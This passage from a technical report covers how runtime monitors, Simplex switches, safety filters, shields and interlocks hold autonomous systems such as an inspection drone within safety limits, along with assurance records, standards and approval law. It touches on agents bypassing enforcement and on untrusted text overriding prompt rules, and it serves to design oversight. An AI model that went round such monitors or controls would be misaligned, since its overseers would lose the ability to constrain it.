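The training rule shows how a questionable instruction could pass the test. In the coded version, an exception counts only if all the conditions above it also hold. The program therefore reaches the exception for physical problems only when the patient has done too few repetitions. If a patient completes every repetition but hurts a knee, the robot shows the next exercise a minute later, and the test would score that as correct. De Sanctis and colleagues put the exception last on purpose, so that the robot would try encouragement before interrupting a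 session. They leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary program, but a physiotherapist might still have questioned the order.

### Conflicts and gaps

Prohibitions rarely conflict if the system can stop. Schneider shows that when monitors enforce rules by halting a program, halting it for one rule never breaks another, so engineers can write the rules separately and run a monitor for each. Duties are harder to combine. Suppose the drone's battery falls below 20% over a crowded square. It must land within two minutes under the landing rule, but constraint B forbids it to go within 10 metres of anyone. Each rule is reasonable and consistent by itself, but the drone cannot obey both. Someone has to decide in advance which rule gives way, or require the operator to plan routes that always keep a clear landing place within reach.

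Careful design can prevent some conflicts. In the simplest version of RSS, each nearby car puts an upper limit on how fast the RSS car may accelerate, so obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that this would not always work if a car also had to speed up when someone approached quickly from behind, because it could then be required to accelerate and brake at once.

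Software can find other conflicts before release. De Sanctis and colleagues declare that the robot must never be required to open and close the door at the same time, then run the rules on random inputs to see whether that ever happens. Their tools also flag rules that can never take effect.

Gaps are harder to find with such tools, which compare the rules with one another and with the requirements engineers have supplied. If nobody thought about visitors who ask the robot for food, the rules may be consistent and still not cover that request. De Sanctis and colleagues list an incomplete rule set among the ways their robot could end up behaving unacceptably with no way to recover. Finding the missing rules takes more hazard analysis, tests of the whole system, and people who know the setting.

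### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Computer scientists distinguish safety properties from liveness properties. A safety property, such as "never leave the airspace", means that something bad never happens. Any violation occurs at an identifiable moment, and nothing later can undo it. A liveness property, such as "the drone eventually returns to base", means that something good eventually happens. A monitor can never declare this property violated, because however long the drone has been away, it might still return.

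Schneider proved that a monitor which watches a program's steps and halts it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. The monitor can use only the steps taken so far, so it can enforce a rule only if no later step could undo a violation.

A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties by halting the program, even though each violation happens at an identifiable moment. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) makes this limit precise by separating the events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" because it can refuse the login. It cannot enforce "deliver within three time units of a request" by halting the system, because the rule is broken by a clock tick, which the monitor cannot prevent.

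Constraint A has the same difficulty, even though it is a safety property. Momentum can carry a drone across the boundary even after the planner's program halts. Designers can enforce the constraint only through the motor commands, which they do control, and they must turn the drone back early enough, at a distance they have to calculate separately. They also need a fallback that does more than halt the program.

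*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proves that monitors that can insert and suppress actions, as well as halt a program, can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. For example, a monitor that can only halt a program cannot guarantee that a customer who pays will receive the goods, because the seller may stop after the payment. A monitor that can hold back the payment until the goods arrive can ensure that no sale is left half-finished.

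Ligatti and colleagues require any such monitor to be sound, meaning that whatever it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves behaviour that already obeys the rule essentially unchanged. A monitor that is not sound misses necessary interventions, and one that is not transparent makes false ones.

### Where the other rules go

Some important rules do not concern single runs at all. Whether a purchasing program treats suppliers fairly, for instance, depends on a pattern across many decisions, and a monitor that sees one order at a time has nothing to object to. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, propose a placement test for deciding which rules belong at run time. It asks four questions about each rule:

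- **Observability:** can the system detect the relevant event before or as it happens?
- **Decidability:** is the rule clear enough for a program to apply?
- **Timeliness:** can an intervention come early enough to reduce the risk without defeating the task?
- **Attestability:** if enforcement is imperfect, can someone later reconstruct from the records what happened?

A rule is a candidate for run-time enforcement if the answers on observability, decidability and timeliness are all yes. If one of them is no but the records are good, the rule goes to audit. The remaining rules belong in the design of the system or with human reviewers. For the inspection drone, the results might look like this:

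| Where the rule goes | When it belongs there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Run-time enforcement | The system can detect the event, apply the rule and act in time | Stay inside the permitted airspace |
| Audit | The system cannot reliably prevent a breach, but records can reveal it | Deliver the inspection images by the agreed date |
| Design | The running system cannot observe what matters, and logs cannot reconstruct it | Use propellers that limit injury if they strike someone |
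| Human judgement | People disagree about what the rule demands | Do not intrude on residents' privacy without good reason |

Many rules must be implemented in more than one place. Koch and Wellbrock give the example of a purchasing agent that must get human approval for orders above a certain amount. Software can block the order until the approval arrives, but auditors also need a record of who gave it, when, and under which version of the policy.

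Koch and Wellbrock consider a rule with poor decidability or timeliness unsuited to run-time enforcement. Forcing it into a monitor can do harm. In one of their scenarios, a company wants its agent to buy only from approved suppliers. A crude check works as written but blocks a legitimate emergency purchase that should have gone through an exception procedure.

The test is based on a review of 24 sources and a worked example, with no experiments. Nobody has measured how often two assessors would put the same rule in the same place. They could easily disagree about constraint B, which keeps the drone 10 metres from people. The rule is clear, and the drone can brake in time if it detects someone early enough. But an assessor cannot tell from the rule alone whether the event is observable, because that depends on how well the camera detects people in shadow, behind scaffolding or against the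 sun.

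## Assigning each constraint to stages, owners and approval gates

Even a constraint that suits run-time enforcement, such as constraint A, depends on people to draw the boundary, measure the braking and notice when either changes. These people may work for different companies, and the constraint can lapse even if each of them does their own job properly, as it does when nobody reports a heavier camera.

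### A record for constraint A

One remedy is a record that stays with the constraint from the first hazard analysis until the last drone retires. In a spreadsheet, each constraint would take up one row. For constraint A, the columns might contain:

| Column | Entry for constraint A |
|---|---|
| Source hazard | The drone leaves its permitted airspace and meets a helicopter approaching the hospital |
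| Formal statement | G (airborne → m ≥ 3), where m is the distance in metres from the drone's estimated position to the boundary |
| Enforcing component | Boundary monitor, version 2.1, with braking to a hover as the fallback |
| Evidence | Proof of the braking rule; measurements of position error; 300 full-speed approaches to a boundary without a breach |
| Owner | The manufacturer's flight-safety engineer until delivery, then the operator's safety manager |
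| Conditions of validity | Speed up to 15 m/s; braking of at least 5 m/s²; position error up to 2.5 m; wind up to 8 m/s; airspace map checked that day |
| Events that reopen approval | New payload, propellers or monitor software; a new kind of site; any breach or near miss |

Later engineers can see from the source hazard why the constraint exists. If a sales manager asks for a smaller safety margin, the constraint's owner can see who might get hurt. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots for radioactive and other hazardous places, recommends tracing each requirement through design and development into the deployed system. A reviewer can then check that the tests concern the property the developers set out to guarantee.

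The evidence entry takes the most planning. *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (Tate, 2019), a briefing from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which advises the US government, sets out a chain from arguments to evidence, measurements and instruments. Part of the argument for constraint A is that the drone's position estimate is never more than 2.5 metres out. The evidence would be position errors recorded close to buildings, where satellite signals bounce off the walls. To measure those errors, the team needs to know the drone's true position, which requires a surveying instrument that can track the drone from the ground. If nobody has budgeted for the instrument, the team can't support that part of the argument.

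Some of the conditions depend on people and equipment outside the drone. The University of York's guidance page *Implementation of a RAS to provide the required behaviour* divides a robotic and autonomous system (RAS) into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. It adds that outside infrastructure can supply some of these components, such as roadside beacons that help a car sense its surroundings. The drone's airspace map is another example, and the operator needs to know who keeps it up to date.

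A new version of the flight planner does not reopen approval, because the enforcement layer does not rely on the planner. This holds only if the flight controller caps the speed at 15 m/s whatever the planner requests. The developers should still test each update, because it could make the drone fly at the boundary more often and trigger more interventions.

### From concept to retirement

At the concept stage, the row may contain only a hazard, a rough wording and an owner. Certification often relies on the assumption that analysts can identify every hazard beforehand and that the list will not change. Fisher and colleagues consider this problematic for systems in complex surroundings. A reviewer should refuse to sign a hazard list that pilots and operators cannot add to. The reviewer should also insist that the owner be a person rather than a department, because otherwise no individual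 is responsible for responding.

When the engineers write the formal requirement, they should also state how much work the system must do. Fisher and colleagues point out that an automated air traffic controller could keep the sky free of conflicts by grounding every aircraft. A drone that never takes off also satisfies constraint A. The reviewer should ask for such a work requirement, for example completing 95% of planned inspections in permitted weather, and reject any number not supported by a derivation or measurement.

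The formula for constraint A also has no exceptions. Fisher and colleagues describe a failing drone that can either crash into a populated area or cross a geofence into an unpopulated one. They argue that its human operator should tell air traffic control and cross the geofence. A reviewer should refuse to sign until someone has decided whether the drone may do this and who or what can lift the constraint. Letting the learned planner lift it would defeat the purpose of the enforcement layer. The constraint could instead be lifted by the remote pilot or by a separate emergency rule that engineers can verify.

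At the design stage, developers settle which monitor will enforce the constraint. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016), in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, warn that developers who add such monitoring late may find it much harder to achieve good performance and to establish confidence in the system. The reviewer should trace every route from the planner to the motors and reject the design if any route bypasses the monitor. The white paper on hazardous places suggests checking a software barrier against the robot's reaction and braking time at full speed. The drone's monitor must step in at least 25.5 metres from the boundary (22.5 for braking and 3 for the margin), plus an allowance for reaction time.

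During building and testing, developers can lose their independent check on the monitor. Tate and colleagues call any means of scoring a system's behaviour against an outside standard a "normative oracle". Developers sometimes find an oracle so useful that they build it into the product. On the Boeing 787, for example, a check for misaligned packets of transponder data became part of the routine that handled them. Nobody set a new standard for the routine or monitored it during testing, so the developers did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

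The drone's developers could make the same mistake. Suppose they write a program that searches flight logs for boundary crossings, then install it on the drone as the monitor. If they keep using it to score the test flights, an error in its map will make the monitor and the testers miss the same breaches. A reviewer should refuse test results scored by the monitor under test. If an independent tracker on the ground recorded no breaches in 300 approaches, the developers could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such approaches end in a breach.

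At approval, the reviewer compares the permission the company requests with the conditions its evidence covers. If the company asks to fly in winds of 12 m/s after testing only up to 8 m/s, the reviewer should refuse that request but could approve flights in lighter winds. Tate and colleagues describe how approvals for a reconnaissance drone might expand in stages. The first would cover light winds over flat ground. Separate approvals for stronger winds and for obstructed ground would follow, and then one for both together.

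Once the drone is in service, its owner has to keep checking the conditions of validity, and a change to any of them may require a new approval. A reviewer should refuse to renew an approval if the operator cannot show which map, payload and monitor version each drone carries.

The record should stay open after the company stops using a drone, because a second-hand buyer might fly it with an old map. A reviewer should close the record only once someone has disabled the drone or a new owner has accepted responsibility for it. The white paper recommends describing how to decommission a robot at the design stage, since some parts may be impossible to decontaminate. The drone maker could also add a way to lock the motors permanently at that stage.

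### What the main frameworks require

Several published frameworks call for the information in this record, under other names. Tate and colleagues base theirs on the driving licence, which allows a person to drive certain vehicles for certain purposes without having to prove that they will never crash. An authority would license an autonomous system to carry out specified missions in specified environments, operating in a stated way. For each important property, the developers would supply a "dependability case", made up of a claim, the evidence and an argument connecting them. Tate and colleagues concluded in 2016 that existing methods were not yet good enough to support fielding systems that can learn.

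The University of York has published two detailed guides. SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole system, including how it behaves outside the conditions its designers intended. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers individual learned components, from their safety requirements and training data to deployment. AMLAS also requires a separate set of verification data that the development team does not see. The drone's boundary monitor contains no machine learning, so the case for constraint A would rest mainly on SACE. The case for constraint B, which depends on a camera recognising people, would also need AMLAS.

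UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, first published in 2020. It requires a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, and lists topics the case must address. It also requires an independent assessment but sets no pass mark for safety and prescribes no particular road test. Developers must choose indicators that would show whether a claim is failing in service. For constraint A, one indicator might be how often the position error exceeds 2.5 metres, because a rise would warn the owner before any drone left its airspace.

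*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written by staff of the US defence department and two research organisations, divides assurance into three phases. In the first, "prepare for assurance", developers write down their claims, the evidence they will need and the rules for accepting it. In the second, "establish assurance", they assess and improve the system until relevant stakeholders accept the main claim. In the third, "maintain assurance", they monitor the system and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and when they discover unexpected risks. The framework does not prescribe acceptable levels of risk or particular roles, so an organisation could follow it closely and still choose a poor owner for constraint A.

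Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system's decisions into three layers. The reactions layer handles rapid control, such as holding the drone steady. The rules layer follows explicit regulations, including constraint A. The principles layer deals with exceptional situations, such as whether to cross the geofence in an emergency. Engineers can then verify each layer with a method suited to it.

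Fisher and colleagues suggest looking for certification requirements in how authorities license people for the same job. A pilot, for example, has to know how to read notices about temporary airspace restrictions. A written exam would be a poor test of this for software, which could memorise the answers without being able to apply them, but an examiner could publish a new restriction and see whether a drone changes its route. Licensing may also omit things that people take for granted, such as common sense and self-preservation, which software developers have to state explicitly and check.

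| Framework | Before building | Before release | In service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tate and colleagues | Testable requirements and an architecture that supports monitoring | A licence limited to certain missions and conditions | Field data to widen or narrow the licence; periodic recertification of learning systems |
| SACE and AMLAS | Operating context, hazardous scenarios and safety requirements | Evidence for the whole system and each learned component | Safe handling of conditions outside the intended context |
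| UL 4600 | A safety case that addresses the listed topics | Independent assessment of the case | Indicators that test the claims |
| Kapusta and colleagues | Claims, plans and rules for acceptance | Stakeholders' acceptance of the main claim | Monitoring and reassessment |
| Fisher and colleagues | Rules and priorities that software can apply | Verification suited to each layer | Run-time checks of expected behaviour |

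A developer could combine the frameworks. The most useful additions to the drone's record would be IDA's restricted licence, which stops a company from using fair-weather evidence to justify flying in storms, and UL 4600's independent assessor, who has less to lose by refusing to sign.

### What the law requires

A company can adopt these frameworks voluntarily, and a customer can require them by contract, but the European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. Article 9 requires providers to manage risks continuously throughout the system's life cycle. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that people can oversee it and override or stop it. Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse information about the system's performance after sale, following a written plan. The Act does not specifically require an enforcement layer.

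The 2024 text applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Providers should take their deadline from the amended Act, not from older guides.

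The Act mostly applies indirectly to civil drones and road vehicles. EU authorities must take its high-risk requirements into account when they write new aviation and vehicle rules, but Articles 9, 14 and 72 do not apply directly to the manufacturers. The inspection drone's maker and operator are subject mainly to the European drone regulations. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

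In the United States, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, provides an unusually explicit example of approval gates. It is a departmental policy, not a statute, and it covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It excludes unarmed platforms, so the inspection drone would fall outside it even if the army flew it. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding:

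| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Developers have demonstrated this, including through training and procedures |
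| Testing | Plans for realistic tests exist | Tests cover realistic conditions, and show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Monitoring | No separate requirement | Arrangements exist to detect changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Legal review | Preliminary | Complete |

The directive also contains a constraint much like the drone's. Designers must ensure that a weapon completes its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those in the earlier approval, but the directive gives no threshold for "substantially".

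Weapons that engage only targets chosen by an operator are exempt from the senior review. So are some operator-supervised defensive systems, such as those that destroy incoming missiles during a sudden attack on a ship or base. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The Congressional Research Service (2026) described the same approvals and waiver in March 2026. Congress has enacted a provision on notification of these waivers, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

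The approval rules are under revision. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to issue an update and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, so a developer should check for a reissued directive before relying on the 2023 approval gates. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the secretary how he would reduce the risks if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited human judgement over the use of force.

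### The paperwork objection

Critics argue that approval processes slow delivery and produce documents instead of safety. The history of Directive 3000.09 gives this view some support. In 2019, seven years after the first version, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or the department had waived it for any that did. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the 2023 revision for keeping the waiver, which it called a significant loophole. If no weapon went through the review in those years, there are no results from that period to show that the review improves safety. Some developers may have avoided designs that would have triggered it, but nobody can tell that from the number of reviews.

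Kapusta and colleagues accept much of the complaint about delay, writing that separate offices for safety, cybersecurity and ethics can make developers repeat tests and produce slightly different reports on the same system. This repeated work can still miss important faults. In their example, a security team tests a robot's software for familiar weaknesses while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Neither considers that an attacker could place a misleading pattern in front of the camera and make the robot move dangerously.

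Their remedy is to collect the evidence in one assurance case that every office can use. They expect clear and consistent requirements to speed up development, but report no trial in which this happened. They also say that programmes will need more detailed instructions to apply the framework.

Approving a system in stages is the best answer to the complaint about delay. Tate and colleagues would allow a surveillance drone to start work in daylight, fair weather and light winds if that were useful enough, while tests for harder conditions continued. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) similarly recommends repeated testing that builds up evidence. Good records can also save work later. If the inspection drone's operator fits a camera that reduces braking to 4 m/s², the owner can find the affected condition in the row, recalculate the stopping distance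 and repeat the boundary tests. Without the record, someone would have to work out which of the drone's constraints depended on its braking.

None of the five frameworks comes with a controlled comparison showing that systems developed under it have fewer accidents. The evidence that process requirements can improve safety comes from other fields. After the submarine USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, the US Navy created SUBSAFE, a certification programme for the parts that keep water out and allow a submarine to surface. Shipyards must document the materials and workmanship in those parts, and inspectors can withhold certification if the documents are missing. The Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Submarine design and training also changed over the same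 period, so SUBSAFE may not explain all of the improvement.

Surgical checklists provide a more direct test, with mixed results. In 2009 Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals around the world introduced a 19-item checklist. Ontario later required its hospitals to use surgical checklists. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues found that deaths at 101 hospitals there had changed from 0.71% to 0.65% of patients, a difference that could have been due to chance. The hospitals reported very high compliance, but some surgeons suspected that staff were ticking the boxes without carrying out the checks.

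An approval process can fail in the same way. Regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX before its two fatal crashes. A company can look for approvals given without proper review by testing its reviewers as well as its drones. For instance, a manager could submit a practice change request for the heavier camera that keeps the old stopping distance, and see whether anyone refuses to sign.

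## Choosing the enforcement architecture

The record for constraint A lists a boundary monitor as the enforcing component and braking to a hover as the fallback. The drone's engineers could, for example, have designed the enforcement layer to redirect the drone instead of stopping it, or made the planner unable to request a dangerous speed.

### Enforcement and advice

In the early 1970s, computer security specialists working for the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to be able to share one computer. They proposed a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use data or a device. It has to meet three conditions:

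- Every action passes through it.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to verify completely.

Engineers still use these conditions, and The Aerospace Corporation's *AC-25* applies them to spacecraft. The conditions also distinguish enforcement from advice. A geo-awareness warning is advice, because the pilot's commands reach the motors whether or not the pilot heeds it. A rule in a language model's prompt is also advice, because untrusted text in the same input can override it, as *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains. If the drone's boundary check ran inside the planner's program, it might cover every command, but a faulty planner update could overwrite it.

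The conditions apply to the finished system, so a well-written rule alone does not satisfy them. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that a software agent's monitored actions obey a written contract whatever the agent proposes. The proof assumes that the monitor intercepts every action and correctly identifies what each one does. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) likewise assumes that each deployment has no route around enforcement, which a design review like the drone's has to check.

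### Simplex

Engineers developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s, partly so that they could try out a new controller on a running machine. It pairs a capable controller with a simple, verified one. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, credit the computer scientist Lui Sha with the summary "using simplicity to control complexity". On the drone, the following cycle would repeat many times a second:

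1. The sensors send the drone's position and velocity to the planner, the fallback controller and the monitor.
2. The planner proposes a command, and the fallback controller prepares its own.
3. The monitor predicts where the drone will be one time step later if it follows the planner's command.
4. If the drone would still be in the safe set, the switch passes the planner's command to the motors unchanged. Otherwise it passes the fallback's command.

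The monitor can check step 4 in two ways. An explicit monitor uses a formula for the safe set that engineers derived beforehand, such as one based on stopping distance. An implicit monitor simulates the fallback controller from the predicted position and checks that the drone would stay within its limits. Simulation helps when engineers can't derive a formula for the safe set, but it takes more computation and covers only the simulated period.

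A Simplex system can "chatter". The fallback slows the drone, the monitor returns control to the planner, the planner speeds up again, and the cycle repeats several times a second. Engineers usually prevent this by requiring a wider safety margin for returning control to the planner than for taking it away.

### Safety filters

A safety filter looks for the permitted command closest to the one the planner proposed. If the planner proposes u₀, the filter chooses the command u that minimises ‖u − u₀‖² while satisfying

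ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0

Here h measures how much room the drone has left, and ḣ is the rate at which that room changes. The engineers choose α, a function that is zero at the limit and grows with h. The drone may therefore use up its room quickly when it is far from the limit, but only more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all once it reaches the limit.

Suppose the drone is 5 metres short of the line where it must stop. Braking at 5 m/s², it can stop in that distance from √(2 × 5 × 5), or about 7 m/s. The planner commands 15 m/s at 45 degrees to the line, which is 10.6 m/s towards the line and 10.6 m/s along it. A filter that allows the highest safe approach speed would cut the speed towards the line to 7 m/s and leave the speed along it unchanged. As the drone got closer, the filter would gradually turn it until it flew parallel to the line, whereas a Simplex switch would already have stopped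 it.

Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, tested switches and filters in a simulation. A spacecraft started 9.85 km from its target under an aggressive controller that ignored its speed limits. It was allowed 10 m/s along each axis, with a lower overall limit close to the target (about 4.3 m/s at 1 km). All four designs kept it within the limits. The average computing times over 100 simulations, as multiples of the fastest, were:

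| Design | Computing time | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit switch | 1.00 | Held the spacecraft at the limit |
| Explicit filter | 3.25 | Slowed it before it reached the limit |
| Implicit switch | 11.31 | Chattered |
| Implicit filter | 13.33 | Looked the same as the explicit filter |

Dunlap and colleagues found in simulation that working out the safe set beforehand saved more computing than choosing a switch over a filter. They recommend explicit designs, which use a predefined safe set, wherever engineers can define one. For operational use, they prefer filters if the computer is fast enough, because filters interfere less and cope better with several constraints. They describe no sensor errors or unexpected forces in the simulation, so it is a better guide to computing requirements than to safety in orbit.

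### Shields

Some rules depend on what has already happened. Suppose the drone must leave the hospital's approach path within 15 seconds of a helicopter warning. The enforcement layer then has to keep track of whether there has been a warning and how long ago.

A shield tracks this with a small state machine, which engineers derive from the rule's temporal-logic formula. They combine it with a simplified model of the drone and work backwards from every violation to find the actions that could make a violation unavoidable. In flight, the shield updates its state, looks up the planner's proposed action and blocks it if it is one of those actions. If the drone would need 20 seconds to leave the middle of the approach path, the shield has to keep it out of that area even when nobody has reported a helicopter.

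*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) describes a related design that does this checking during operation. The primary controller proposes a sequence of future commands, and the decision logic simulates them. It accepts and stores the sequence only if the simulation ends in a region where a backup controller can keep to the rule. If a later sequence fails the check, the system follows the stored one back to that region and the backup controller takes over permanently. The proof covers deterministic systems, in which the same command in the same state always has the same result, so it does not cover a drone in gusty wind.

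### Interlocks and permissions

An interlock makes an action impossible until some condition holds, as Saxby's mechanism did with railway signals. NASA's *SWE-134* requires safety-critical software to reject out-of-sequence commands that could cause a hazard, and requires an operator to take at least two independent actions to override a software function. An interlock on the drone could stop the motors from starting until someone has loaded that day's airspace map.

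Permissions do the same job in software. In the design proposed in *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), an agent that manages cloud computers has no credentials for changing them. It has to send each request to a broker. The cloud service accepts changes only from the broker, so an agent that bypasses the broker still can't change anything.

This is the strongest protection when the system never needs the capability. If the system needs it occasionally, the broker must decide which requests to allow, and it may not have enough information to do so immediately. *Kairos* (2026) proposes holding an agent's outgoing actions in a staging area and checking them before they take effect. This works for a payment, which can be delayed, but not for a drone approaching a boundary at 15 m/s.

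### The choice for constraint A

| Design | Guarantee | Loss of performance | Computing cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The system stays in the safe set if the monitor's model is right and the fallback works | The task stops while the fallback is in control | Low with a formula; about 11 times higher with simulation in the docking test | Switching too late, or chattering |
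| Safety filter | The same, for every constraint in the calculation | Small and gradual | 3 to 13 times that of the explicit switch in the docking test | No command satisfies all the constraints, or the calculation finishes late |
| Shield | The modelled system never breaks the temporal rule | Some blocked actions would have been harmless | High beforehand, low in operation | The model leaves out something important, or has too many states to analyse |
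| Interlock or permission | The action is impossible while the lock holds | The system loses that capability | Almost none | Another route exists, or the lock blocks an emergency action |

Simplex with an explicit monitor suits constraint A best. The engineers already have a formula for the stopping distance, and the drone needs a braking routine anyway. The resulting program is small enough to verify. Stopping in mid-air interrupts an inspection but does little harm. A car that stopped suddenly on a motorway might cause a crash, so its designers would have more reason to use a filter.

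A filter would let the drone inspect walls close to the boundary without repeated stops, but the engineers would also have to verify the optimisation software and show that it always finishes in time. Constraint A does not need a shield because it depends only on where the drone is and how it is moving. Permissions alone are not enough, since the planner must be able to send the drone towards the boundary. The engineers should still use two interlocks, the map interlock and the flight controller's speed cap.

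If the stops become a nuisance, the engineers can put a filter in front of the switch and treat it as part of the unproven planner. A fault in the filter would then cause a stop rather than a breach. Dunlap and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which a backup controller takes over if the filter is not enough and keeps control until a specified condition is met.

### What ASTM F3269-21 requires

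ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), numbered F3269-21, sets out requirements for this kind of architecture. ASTM is an international standards organisation, and it wrote the document mainly for drones. The standard calls the primary controller the "complex function" and surrounds it with four kinds of component:

| Component | What it does | Main requirements |
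|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Turns incoming data into data the other components can rely on | Check unproven data for invalid values; check all data for consistency with known behaviour; report the accuracy and delay of its outputs |
| Safety monitor | Decides which controller is in charge | Watch continuously for signs that the aircraft will leave its safe state; select exactly one controller at a time; follow a priority order if there are several fallbacks |
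| Switch | Connects the selected controller to the aircraft | Take instructions only from the safety monitor; pass on exactly one output at all times |
| Recovery function | Acts as the fallback controller | Use only checked data; have an output ready when selected; keep the aircraft within its bounds |

The input manager passes sensor data to the monitor and the recovery function. The complex function sends its commands to the switch and, if the monitor checks those commands directly, also to the monitor through the input manager. The monitor then selects which source the switch uses. A person can act as the complex function or as a recovery function.

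Designers must define two limits. If the aircraft crosses the "trigger threshold", the recovery function takes over. If it then crosses the "predefined bounds", the run-time assurance system has failed. For the drone, the bound is the 3-metre margin inside the boundary, and the threshold is the distance at which the monitor must step in. Designers must also quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

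They must also work out the system's "coverage", the conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and at least one recovery function can deal with it. The aircraft may rely on run-time assurance only within its coverage. If the drone's monitor works in any wind but its braking is proven only in winds up to 8 m/s, the coverage ends at 8 m/s.

Some important measures are recommended but not required. Designers "should" set an acceptable false-alarm rate, prevent chattering and avoid using run-time assurance to make up for a poor complex function. A drone could therefore meet the mandatory requirements and still stop too often to be useful.

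Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the standard, explain that the four components need the same level of assurance that the complex function's job would otherwise require. If that job is at aviation's highest level of safety criticality, the monitor, switch and fallback must all meet that level. The architecture therefore saves work only if these components are simpler than the complex function. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a presentation from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, asks whether engineers can always build such a monitor and fallback. They can for constraint A, but constraint B needs a monitor that can detect people.

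### Simplex around neural networks

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two Simplex systems in which a neural network was the primary controller. In each, the network and the enforcement layer ran on the same chip. A hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into virtual machines, kept them apart. The network ran on ordinary Linux in a "rich domain". The monitor, the fallback and the motor connections were in a "safe domain", so the network could not command the motors directly.

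The first system balanced a pole on a rotating arm. Its monitor calculated an instability index, which was 0 when the pole was balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback could reliably recover. The fallback took over when the index reached 1 and kept control until the index fell below 0.1, to prevent rapid switching between the network and the fallback. When the researchers pushed the pole hard, the network started to lose control and the fallback stabilised the pole.

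The motor needed a new command every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles through the network took 3.98 milliseconds. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 cycles without an overrun cannot rule out an overrun rate of about one in 3,300 cycles, or one every 13 seconds. If an overrun does occur, the monitor detects that the network's output is not fresh and switches to the fallback. To save time, the researchers left out the one-step prediction that Simplex needs for its guarantee. They say this never caused a problem in their experiments.

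The second system was a small rover that drove along a 20-metre corridor. The monitor received the distances to walls and obstacles from a lidar, a sensor that uses laser light. As the rover got closer to something, the enforcement layer limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the layer triggered a stop within one lidar cycle of 100 milliseconds. In another run, they simulated an attack that doubled the network's top speed to 2 m/s. The enforcement layer slowed the rover several times, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop.

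Nesti and colleagues kept the zones at the rover's sides small to avoid false stops in the narrow corridor. They justified this partly by noting that the network never commanded more than 1 m/s. The safety argument therefore relied on the unproven controller, and the simulated attack broke the 1 m/s assumption. The rover still completed the run, but one run is little evidence that the side zones are large enough at 2 m/s. The experiment shows that the architecture works on real hardware but does not give a failure rate.

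### A monitor for the whole mission

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, studied commands that are safe to carry out but ruin the mission. A simulated car had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted regions and reach its goal on a limited fuel budget. The researchers inserted faults into its high-level commands, so that it might skip a checkpoint or head into a restricted region. They ran each enforcement design 108 times, with the same traffic and faults for every design:

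| Enforcement layer | Missions completed | Faults detected | Runs that entered a restricted region |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% |
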